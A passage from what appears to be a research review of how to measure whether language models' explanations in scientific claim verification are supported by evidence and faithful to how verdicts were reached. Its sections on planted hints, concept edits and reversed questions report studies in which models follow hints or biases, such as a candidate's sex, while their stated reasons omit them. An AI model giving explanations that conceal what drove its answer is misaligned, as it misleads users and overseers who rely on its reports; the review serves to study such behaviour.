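The failure rate does not measure how often models hallucinate. The number check rejected "2400.0" because the evidence had "2400.00", and all 841 of Sonnet's failures after repair involved citing the wrong type of evidence. The checks can also miss errors, because a model that leaves the record empty can write anything in the explanation itself. Gupta tested only credit-card explanations. A scientific version would need looser rules for numbers, because many scientific comparisons depend on arithmetic that the number check would reject. For example, the drug A trial reports 20 strokes among 500 patients and 40 among 500, so "risk fell by 4 percentage points" is correct but would fail the check.

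### The Supported Faithfulness Score

Shin (2026) introduced the Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS) in *The Reasoning Trap* to compare debate between models with simpler ways of getting a verdict. SFS applies the FActScore approach to the evidence in the prompt, with a stricter test of support.

GPT-4o first splits the explanation into atomic statements c₁ to c_N. Each must contain a single subject and predicate and be checkable without the others. GPT-4o leaves out remarks about the method of reasoning, since no evidence could support them, and splits "X because Y" into X and Y. This split loses the claim that Y is the reason for X, which can be false even when X and Y are both true.

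Two models then compare each statement with every passage e in the evidence E. The first, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) that reflects its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors, written sim(cᵢ, e), is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same content. The second, DeBERTa-v3-large, is an entailment model. Its output becomes verified(cᵢ, e), which is 1 if the estimated probability that e entails cᵢ reaches a threshold, normally 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The statement's score comes from its best passage:

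sᵢ = max over e in E of sim(cᵢ, e) × verified(cᵢ, e).

The final score is the plain average:

SFS = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

The entailment test is needed because statements can be similar but contradictory. "Risk fell" and "risk rose", for example, have similar vectors. The reason for multiplying by similarity is less clear. Shin argues that it screens out statements entailed by evidence the model never had, but the formula considers only passages in E, so that case cannot arise. Multiplying by similarity lowers the score of correct statements that are worded differently from the source. It also makes the score harder to interpret. GPT-4o's single answers on SciFact averaged about 0.35, which could mean that 39% of the statements passed with a similarity of 0.9, or that all of them passed with a similarity of 0.35.

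### SFS on the drug A example

Suppose that each sentence of the drug A evidence is a separate passage. A correct explanation makes three statements: risk fell from 8% to 4% in the older group, it fell from 8% to 2% in the younger group, and the younger patients therefore benefited more. S2, on the older group, entails the first statement, and S3, on the younger group, entails the second. If the similarity is 0.9 in both cases, each of these statements scores 0.9. The third statement scores 0 because it follows only from S2 and S3 together, and no single passage entails it. The explanation's SFS is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.60.

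The explanation based only on the older group gave the wrong verdict, that the evidence supports the claim. If its only statement is that risk fell from 8% to 4% in patients over 70, its SFS is 0.90.

| Explanation | Statement scores | SFS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the comparison | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 |
| Correct figures, comparison left out | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Older group only, wrong verdict | 0.9 | 0.90 |
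| S1 copied word for word | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Verdict with no explanation | None | 0 by convention |

The correct explanation loses 0.30 by including the one step that justifies its verdict. Treating the whole abstract as a single passage would remove this penalty if the entailment model could do the arithmetic needed for the comparison. Similarity would probably drop, because the vector for a whole abstract also reflects everything else in it. If similarity were 0.7 for every statement, the correct explanation's score would at best equal the one-sided explanation's 0.70. If the entailment model failed at the arithmetic, the correct explanation would score only (0.7 + 0.7 + 0) / 3 = 0.47.

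A better solution would let a checker combine passages. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) prompts a judge to do this for whole claims. The judge marks a passage as partial if it establishes only a premise, and may return "supported" only when the cited passages together establish every part of the claim. If the same rule were applied to atomic statements, the drug A comparison would get full credit.

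SFS also doesn't check whether statements are relevant. An explanation that copies S1, which contains only the fact that investigators randomised 2,000 patients, scores 1.00 even though it is useless. Human annotators for FActScore could label a fact irrelevant, and they often did for PerplexityAI, which tended to copy search results that had little to do with the question.

Near-empty explanations are also a problem. An output with no statements makes the formula 0/0, which Shin treats as a score near zero. Debate that ended in a bare majority vote averaged 0.006 for this reason. Yet one copied sentence is enough to raise the score from the bottom of the scale to the top. Shin acknowledges that adding a well-supported statement can lower the average if it scores below the others, and therefore recommends reporting the number of statements and the share of the evidence that the explanation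 cites.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) directly measures what models leave out. "Faithfulness" here again means support. The study used Formula One timing data, from which a program can list every fact that matters to a decision such as when to change tyres. Precision is the share of a model's statements that the data support, and recall is the share of the relevant facts that the model states correctly. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six models, 0.89, but covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last on F1, which combines precision and recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lower precision, 0.82, but covered 84% of the facts and came first. With a prompt that asked for every supportable fact, average recall across five models fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

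Scientific papers don't come with a complete list of relevant facts, but the rationale sentences in SciFact or the marked facts in NLI4CT could serve as a partial list. The one-sided explanation of drug A uses only one of the two rationale sentences, so reporting its recall of 50% alongside its SFS of 0.90 would show the omission.

### What the checks of SFS establish

Shin mainly tested whether changing one part of SFS would change how it ranks different ways of getting a verdict. Three ways of measuring similarity gave rank correlations of 0.94 to 1.00. Varying the entailment threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 left the order unchanged and shifted the scores by at most 0.05. Longer explanations did not generally score higher (the correlation between length and SFS was −0.02 across 13,630 outputs).

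Shin then replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the splitter, using 150 explanations. The two models' lists of statements overlapped by only 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models often disagreed about how many statements a text contained (the correlation between their counts was 0.57). The rankings were identical, but they covered only three conditions, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. Differences between splitters also matter more for a single explanation than for an average over hundreds, so SFS may be stable enough to compare two systems but not to grade one explanation.

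Another check compared pairs of explanations that reached the same verdict on the same claim under different conditions. SFS differed by more than 0.05 in 70% of these pairs, so it doesn't simply measure accuracy. But random scores would also pass this check, and the check doesn't show whether the explanation with the higher SFS is better.

The comparison with FActScore is the most informative because the two measures disagree. Their scores correlate at 0.61, but one form of debate scored well above a single answer on FActScore (0.59 against 0.32) and well below it on SFS (0.21 against 0.35). Shin's explanation is that debate produces fluent text whose individual facts are true but whose reasoning is no longer grounded in the evidence. That may be right, but debaters may also compare and combine findings more often, which SFS penalises, as the drug A example shows. Reading a sample of the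 statements that scored zero would help to decide between these explanations.

### Do people agree on what counts as supported?

Human ratings could have settled which measure to believe. Shin planned to test whether SFS correlated with them but did not compute the correlation because the raters disagreed so much. Ten people in a Korean group each rated 30 explanations for claims from FEVER, the Wikipedia dataset, and three people in an English group each rated 200 for claims from SciFact. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for "faithfulness", meaning how well the evidence supported it, and said whether it contained an unsupported claim.

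Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters. It equals (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. For the 1 to 5 scores in the English group, P was 0.222 and Pₑ was 0.217, which gives a kappa of 0.006. Kappa was 0.018 in the Korean group. All three English raters gave the same score to 4.5% of the explanations, and three people picking scores at random would agree 4% of the time.

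Two people took part in both groups, and their average scores changed by 0.8 and 1.4 points.

| Rater | Average score, Korean group | Average score, English group | Flagged as unsupported, Korean group | Flagged as unsupported, English group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.97 | 2.77 | 100% | 72% |
| L | 4.68 | 3.28 | 5% | 52.5% |

Shin concludes that human ratings, as researchers in this field usually collect them, are too unstable to calibrate an automatic measure against. He leaves open whether training, expert raters or a more detailed rubric would help.

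The shifts between groups are weak evidence for it, because the language, the dataset and the explanations all changed at once. The two raters also moved towards each other. They had the lowest and highest averages of the ten people in the Korean group, and extreme results usually become less extreme on a second measurement. Rater H flagged every explanation in that group and rater L hardly any, so they had probably understood the question differently from the start.

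Answers to the yes-or-no question also suggest that the rubric contributed to the low agreement. The same three English raters, with the same training, read the same explanations, and their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.58 on this narrower question, compared with −0.01 to 0.03 on the 1 to 5 scale.

A single score for a whole text leaves each rater to decide how much one error matters. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied this in four sets of summaries that people had labelled as supported or not. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unsupported, but the human labels often followed the average quality of the sentences more closely than this strict rule. In one set, all five models used as judges found an unsupported sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had approved, and a manual review of a sample confirmed 22 of the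 28 flagged sentences as errors. If some of Shin's raters averaged and others applied the strict rule, they could disagree about the score while agreeing about every statement. The bias also affects how checkers score on LLM-AggreFact, which uses some of these labels, so a strict checker can lose points there for correctly marking a summary as unsupported.

People agree far more when they judge smaller units under clearer instructions. Annotators for Min and colleagues agreed on 88% to 96% of single facts. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators judged whether quotations fully, partly or not at all supported 70 clinical statements, and reached a kappa of 0.85. In *RFEval* (2026), eight graduate students were trained to assess the reasoning of language models. Their agreement was 0.92 on which position a text took and 0.70 on whether it contained a flaw.

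Clear instructions don't guarantee agreement. Gupta gave three people the seemingly mechanical task of checking whether the names and numbers in a statement appeared in the evidence, and got a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48. In his second study, on whether the evidence was of the right type, the majority agreed with the program's rejection in 88% of cases, but kappa was only 0.19. Kappa can be low when nearly all items have the same correct answer, because chance agreement is then high. That cannot explain Shin's result, where chance agreement was only about 22%.

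Given these studies, Shin's result is more likely due to the rubric and the size of the unit than to a general inability to judge support. None of the studies tests this directly, because nobody has had trained annotators label Shin's explanations statement by statement. Those labels would also provide the human comparison that SFS still lacks.

### Language models as judges of support

Where trained annotators agree with each other, current language models tend to agree with them to a similar degree. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had kappas of 0.86 and 0.81 with the two annotators. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three domain experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of their annotations of scientific reasoning, and with a language model on 95.7%.

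A judge needs to see the evidence to tell whether it supports an explanation. Gupta asked GPT-4o which of two credit-card explanations was more useful, without showing it the evidence. GPT-4o preferred explanations written from a brief summary to those whose statements had passed all four checks, and it chose the first explanation 83% of the time. Its preferences reflected fluency and order more than whether the evidence supported the explanations.

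Shin also used six language models to judge 15 explanations that his theory predicted would be poorly grounded. The human raters identified none of these as poorly grounded, while the models identified 40% on average. This doesn't show that the models were more accurate, because the answers counted as correct came from his theory.

The remaining disagreements are often about strictness. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared model judges with two annotators who used a shared codebook and had agreed on 87.8% of a joint sample. GPT-5.2 missed only one of the 46 statements that one annotator considered unsupported, but it rejected 12 that the other had accepted. Most of those 12 were borderline cases that it treated as overstated. For example, "Drug A halved strokes in older patients" would be borderline if the trial covered only people over 70 with high blood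 pressure. A stronger judge cannot resolve such cases, because the answer depends on how much overstatement the rubric allows.

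## Does the explanation reflect how the verdict was reached?

An explanation's text doesn't reveal how the model reached its verdict, so testing faithfulness takes an experiment. In most of these experiments, researchers record a model's verdict and explanation, change one factor, and run the model again. If the verdict changes, that factor had an influence, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the verdict stays the same, the explanation should not have presented that factor as decisive. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not.

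Few researchers have run such tests on claim verification, and tests on scientific claims are hard to find. Most of the results below come from exam questions, general fact-checking and questions about well-known facts.

### Removing the cited sentences

If a model says that its verdict rests on certain sentences, researchers can delete them and see what happens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its verdict when it reads the full text x, and let r be the sentences it cites. Then

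comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

rationale sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

High comprehensiveness means that the model needed the cited sentences. Rationale sufficiency near zero means that those sentences alone were enough to produce the verdict. DeYoung and colleagues call this second measure just "sufficiency", but it does not measure whether an argument justifies its conclusion.

Suppose a model gives "contradicted" a probability of 0.90 for drug A and cites S2 and S3, which report the strokes in each age group. The probability drops to 0.30 without those two sentences and to 0.88 with only those two. The first drop, 0.60, is comprehensiveness and the second, 0.02, is rationale sufficiency, and both are good scores. If the model had taken its verdict from memory, the probability might still be 0.85 without S2 and S3, for a comprehensiveness of only 0.05. The verdict would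 then barely depend on the text, and rationale sufficiency would look excellent whichever sentences the model cited, so it means little without comprehensiveness.

A text with sentences missing can also be unlike anything in the model's training data, and that alone may lower the probability the model gives its verdict. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how far this can distort the scores by adding a component that detects whether the input has parts missing and adjusts the model's confidence accordingly. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen rationales from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 on the full texts stayed at 58.2.

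Deleting any words leaves gaps in the text, so it helps to compare deleting the cited words with deleting random ones. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) made this comparison for seven language models. In nearly a third of their English tests with deletion, removing the highlighted words had less effect than removing random ones. When they replaced words with other text instead of deleting them, scores differed by up to 44 percentage points. A single comprehensiveness score therefore depends partly on how researchers remove the words.

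One deletion is also not enough when an abstract repeats its main finding. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, handle this by deleting repeatedly. The model gives a verdict and cites sentences, the researchers remove those sentences, and the model judges the claim again using what is left. Once no evidence remains, the right answer is "not enough evidence". If a₀ is the share of original verdicts that are correct, and a₁ is the share of claims that still get that original label after one round, the immediate sensitivity is

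1 − a₁/a₀.

A model that gives the original label for 90% of claims at the start and 54% after one round scores 0.4. An ideal model scores close to 1 if the cited sentences were the only evidence.

In one example from Deng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B correctly judged that the evidence supports "Queen is a British rock band formed in London". After the researchers removed the sentence that says so, it gave the same verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence. When they repeated this across many claims, the share of original verdicts that Llama 3.1 8B kept levelled off well above zero. They conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence. The persistent verdicts show that something other than the cited sentences affects the result. But as the researchers acknowledge, a model could also have used the right sentence and cited the wrong one, so it is harder to establish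 that models rely more on memory. The researchers then trained models on pairs of texts with and without the evidence, rewarding "not enough evidence" for texts without it. This improved the scores, but it teaches models to abstain when evidence is missing, not necessarily to explain their verdicts faithfully.

For newer models, the closest test is another experiment in the medical exam study by Afolabi and colleagues. ChatGPT-5, Claude and Gemini answered in up to five steps and, for each step, quoted the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that many steps played no causal role. But a patient description usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use all of them and still give the same answer when one is blacked out. Afolabi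 and colleagues accept that single removals give only a lower bound on the steps' influence.

They also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. This is weak evidence, because each model got only 8 to 14 questions wrong and the difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT-5. Models can also change their answers between identical runs, and an uncertain wrong answer is more likely to change than a confident right one. Running the unaltered questions several times would show how many of the changes were noise.

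Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that removal tests don't suit language models, partly because a model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. But they add that if a verdict stays the same after its stated basis is removed, this can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. In claim verification, the possibility that a model is relying on its training is therefore a reason to run the test.

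### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add something the explanation ought to mention, instead of removing something it cites. They ask a question with and without a hint and keep the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option. The hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt changed, so they check whether the explanation mentions it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test widely known. It gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and justified it with reasons that didn't mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden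 in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Newer models seem less sensitive to subtle patterns but still follow explicit hints. When Afolabi and colleagues made (B) the right option in every worked example, the three models they tested wrongly chose (B) in only 1% or 2% of cases. But when the prompt stated that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Random variation between runs cannot explain changes this large. Claude mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of its explanations, but it followed such hints about as often as the other two models, which almost never mentioned them.

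How much a reader learns also depends on which text they see. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer, and many products show only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers from 12 open-weight models that a misleading hint had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would learn about the hint in about a third of cases.

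An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false, since the model might have weighed both the hint and the reasons it gave. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tried to tell chance omissions from systematic ones by sampling many explanations for each question and estimating how often at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. For a hint attributed to a professor, this figure reached almost 90% with 16 samples for one small model, Gemma 3 4B. It rose more slowly for the two other models and stayed below 50%. For hints given as black squares or metadata, more samples made almost no difference, so those omissions look systematic.

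This distinction helps a developer more than a reader, who normally sees only one explanation. Suppose a clinician types "I believe drug A works better in older patients" above the trial report, and the model agrees with her because of that remark. If the explanation she sees doesn't mention the remark, it is incomplete, even if 1 in 16 alternative explanations would have mentioned it. She would probably trust the verdict less if she knew why the model agreed with her.

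### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before the verdict, researchers can edit the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed.

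The written reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Accuracy on the easiest science set was 96% with or without the reasoning, while on the algebra problems reasoning raised it from 28% to 43%. The model probably relied on its written reasoning mainly where it could not find the answer without it. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models mostly depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones. For drug A, a 2026 model may be able to compare four stroke counts without writing anything down. If so, cutting its reasoning would not change the verdict.

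Two other tests checked whether reasoning text helps for some reason other than its apparent meaning. Replacing the text with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording it made little difference, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the wording.

An unchanged answer does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues point out that a model may settle on an answer early and then accurately describe why. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same with and without reasoning when the model had a strong initial belief, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak. Using unchanged answers to detect unfaithful explanations would then flag the wrong cases.

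*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) applies this kind of test to fact verification. The model, LLaDA, can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, so the researchers could hold a wrong verdict in place and have the model write the justification around it. In half the cases, the model justified the wrong verdict, using faulty logic (37%) or invented facts (13%). The researchers then kept these corrupted justifications unchanged, masked words such as "true" and "supported" that would give the verdict away, and had the model fill in the verdict. The verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification.

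LLaDA usually reaches a verdict within its first few steps and writes the justification afterwards, but the finished justification can still change the verdict. So if corrupting the reasoning changes the verdict, that doesn't show that the reasoning originally produced it. Models that write from left to right may behave differently.

### Editing one concept

The tests above show whether one particular factor influenced an answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares everything that influences an answer with everything the explanations mention. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 was asked which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, and chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills, but never sex.

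To make this systematic, a second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept C is

effect(C) = average over the edits of D( P(answer | edited question) ‖ P(answer | original question) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The researchers also record how often the explanations imply that C mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mention rates across the concepts, so it is high when explanations mention influential concepts more often than unimportant ones.

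They tested three models on 30 questions designed to expose social bias and on 30 medical exam questions, with 50 responses per question. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

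The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain. Single cases are more informative. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and then refused food and fluids. Removing her mental state on arrival from the question changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept (an effect of 0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor reading the explanations would have misjudged which finding most affected the answers.

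GPT-4o's score on the same question was also low (0.13), but this is weaker evidence that its explanations were unfaithful. Mental state was among its most influential concepts with an effect of just 0.04, so no single edit changed its answers much and an explanation had little influence to report. The score is a correlation, so it doesn't reflect the size of the effects. The method also depends on the second model changing only one concept at a time, and Matton and colleagues report that this sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, as a patient's symptoms and test results often are.

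Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model's answers vary between runs and can also shift after a trivial change of wording. Repeated sampling addresses the first problem because it measures how the whole distribution of answers shifts. To address the second, researchers need a control edit that rewords the question without changing any of its concepts.

### Reversing the question

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoid artificial hints and gaps by asking ordinary questions in both directions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". Answering "no" to both is a contradiction. They put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, with 10 responses per question.

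Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered "no" in most responses, explaining that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. Either explanation might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering "no" and generated its reasons afterwards.

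A model could answer one pair inconsistently by chance, so the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, but much of that came from ambiguous questions, which can make a model look unfaithful when it isn't. The researchers then filtered these questions out.

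The wording of a question might also explain some unfaithful pairs by changing which facts the model recalls. It cannot explain the pairs, typically 18% of the unfaithful ones, in which the model recalled the same facts and changed only its argument. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is better for spotting unreliable answers than for confirming reliable ones. The stronger models' low rates of unfaithfulness apply to short factual comparisons, where the model answers from memory and has no evidence to misreport.

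### Reversing the evidence

The most direct test for claim verification keeps the claim fixed and reverses the evidence. In the drug A example, if we swap the figures in S2 and S3, strokes fall from 8% to 2% in patients over 70 and from 8% to 4% in younger patients, which supports the claim.

The swap avoids several of the problems above because it leaves no gaps, and both versions read naturally and contain the same numbers. Keeping the claim fixed also matters. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) points out that if researchers change the claim along with the evidence, a model can get the new label right by reading only the claim.

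Suppose that a model first answers "contradicted" and explains this by comparing the two groups. After the swap, it could respond in several ways.

| New verdict | New explanation | What this indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Compares the new figures | The verdict depends on the figures, as both explanations imply |
| Supported | Mentions only the older group | The verdict depends on the figures, but the explanation may be incomplete |
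| Contradicted | Repeats the old figures or miscompares the new ones | Something other than the figures probably settled the verdict, and the original explanation hid it |
| Contradicted | States that the trial conflicts with earlier findings | The model overrode the evidence but disclosed this, so the new explanation may be faithful |
| Not enough evidence | Any | The swap had an effect, but the model may be unsure of the figures or torn between them and memory |

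A verdict that stays at "contradicted" doesn't by itself prove that the model is relying on memory. The model might be bad at comparing risks, or might tend to predict that younger patients respond better to any drug. Three more measurements would separate these possibilities. Asking for a verdict on the claim alone shows the model's verdict without evidence. Giving the same figures for a drug with an invented name shows whether the model can do the comparison. Running every version about 20 times shows how much the verdict varies by chance. If the model handles the invented drug correctly but still answers "contradicted" for the real one, memory is the most likely cause.

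Real abstracts need more careful editing than three sentences do, because the conclusion usually repeats the finding. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) edits one fact in a passage and updates every repetition of it. Its standard for the response is also stricter, because the new reasoning should first differ from the old where it uses the changed fact and then lead to the new answer. For 71% of its 7,276 questions, this process produced an edit and a response that passed all the checks. For drug A, a model would pass if its reasoning stayed the same up to the first stroke rate and then reached "supported". Some findings are also too well known to reverse convincingly. A model that rejects a trial in which smoking prevents lung cancer may have detected the alteration.

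### Memory against evidence

Several studies have measured how often models rely on memory over conflicting information in the prompt, though they mostly score verdicts, not explanations. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that models often relied on memory alone when asked to reason from a premise that conflicted with what they learned in training.

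Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested how models respond to evidence that contradicts a verdict they are confident in. They asked seven models for verdicts on political and general claims several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident if it always gave the same verdict. They then supplied false evidence written by GPT-4o if the confident verdict was right, and true evidence if it was wrong. Four of the models show the range of results.

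| Model | Gave up a right verdict after false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict after true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 31% |

Sun and colleagues want models to reach true verdicts, so they count it as a success when DeepSeek-V3 resists false evidence. In an evidence-reversal test, the same behaviour counts as a failure because the task is to report what the evidence shows. Both ways of scoring are valid, but a system's designers have to choose one and tell the model which they want.

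All seven models, including the three not shown, kept a confident wrong verdict more than half the time even when shown true evidence. Surprisingly, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B changed their verdicts far more often when shown false evidence than when shown true evidence. One possible reason is that the false passages, which GPT-4o wrote, contradict the claim bluntly, whereas real evidence is often indirect. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn about this kind of artefact in synthetic text. The models tested date from 2023 to 2025, and within a model family the larger ones balanced memory and evidence better.

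*Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, by Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues, comes closest to a test with scientific claims. Its dataset, MSVEC2, has 138 claims from fact-checking sites and science news, each paired with an abstract. Twenty-three college students and five models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, judged from prior knowledge whether each claim was true. The students were right 71% of the time and the models 81% to 90%, with GPT-4o the most accurate. A model could therefore often give a correct verdict on claims like these without reading the abstract.

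The participants also judged whether each abstract supported the claim, refuted it or left it open. The precision and recall reported by Curtis and colleagues imply that GPT-4o, without worked examples, got 81 of 123 abstracts right, or 66%. This isn't directly comparable with its 90% from memory, because this task has three labels instead of two. Its errors were lopsided. Only 16 of its 33 "refutes" answers were right, and the mistakes included at least 15 of the 54 abstracts that left the claim open.

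GPT-4o could wrongly answer "refutes" because it remembered that a claim was false and reported that instead of what the abstract showed, or because it treated every unsupported claim as refuted (the closed-world rule). When the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, its wrong "refutes" answers fell from 17 to 2 and its accuracy rose to 80%. The examples could not have changed what it remembered, so confusion about the labels probably explains much of the problem. But the examples may also have led it to rely more on the abstract. Curtis and colleagues scored the two tasks separately. Matching each wrong label with the same model's answer from memory would show how often the two agree, and reversing the abstracts' findings would show whether memory was the cause.

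## Is the reasoning enough to justify the verdict?

A model can take every figure in its explanation from the evidence, base its verdict on those figures, and still leave out the step that would settle the claim, as in the "older group only" explanation of drug A. Sufficient reasoning has to cover everything the claim asserts, so testing for it requires examining the claim as well as the evidence.

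### The full standard and a shortcut

Liu and colleagues consider the closed-world rule the right standard for scientific claims. This rule accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, so their tests have two labels instead of three.

They suspected that models often take a shortcut, which they call salient-constraint checking. The model checks only the part of the claim that the evidence addresses most directly, c*, and gives the result as its verdict on the whole claim. It therefore accepts the claim whenever a single piece of evidence entails c*. "Salient" here means easy to check in one place, which isn't necessarily what matters most to a reader.

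The shortcut accepts the drug A claim based on S2 alone, which shows that the drug lowers risk in patients over 70. The full standard also requires support for the claim's comparison with younger patients. It rejects the claim because S2 and S3 together contradict that comparison.

### Why older datasets cannot separate the two

Suppose the false claim were "Drug A raises stroke risk in patients over 70". S2 contradicts it outright, so the shortcut and the full standard both reject it. Both also accept a claim whose parts are all true. Most false claims in NLI4CT, SCITAB and SciVer are likewise contradicted outright, so a model could score high on these datasets using either procedure.

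Other datasets have similar weaknesses. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that the refuted claims in MuSciClaims, a dataset of claims about figures, are also edited versions of true ones. SciClaimEval edits the figure or table instead, but a model might still catch the change by checking a single cell.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, studied what kind of reasoning these datasets require. They had GPT-4o-mini reason step by step through 30,400 examples from LLM-AggreFact, the collection commonly used to test claim checkers, and kept the 24,100 in which its verdict matched the human label. Its most common strategy by far was to find a passage that stated or paraphrased the claim. It combined information from several places much less often, although it did so in about half of the cases in one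 set of news summaries. Discarding the examples that GPT-4o-mini got wrong probably removed many that required combining facts, so the true share of such examples may be higher.

Older tools can also check only part of a claim. *Inconsistent Reasoning Attacks to Identify Weaknesses in Automatic Scientific Claim Verification Tools* (Islam, Ellison and colleagues, 2025) showed that MultiVerS, a specialised checker from 2022, sometimes accepts a refuted claim when it is joined to a supported one.

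### False claims whose obvious parts are true

To separate the two procedures, Liu and colleagues needed false claims that pass the easy checks. They took true claims from the three datasets and had GPT-5-mini build a graph of the evidence behind each one, in three layers:

- five observations, each a fact that the evidence states directly
- three context statements, each combining at least two observations
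- three interpretations, each combining at least two context statements.

GPT-5-mini then altered one context statement or interpretation, left the observations unchanged, and wrote a false claim based on the altered version. In one example, a chart shows the accuracy of two image-recognition models as noise increases. The true claim is that one model scores about 0.37 at noise level 3, compared with 0.22 for the other. The false claim is that the first model keeps a similar lead across most noise levels. The lead at level 3 is real, so a reader has to check the rest of the chart to see that the second claim is wrong.

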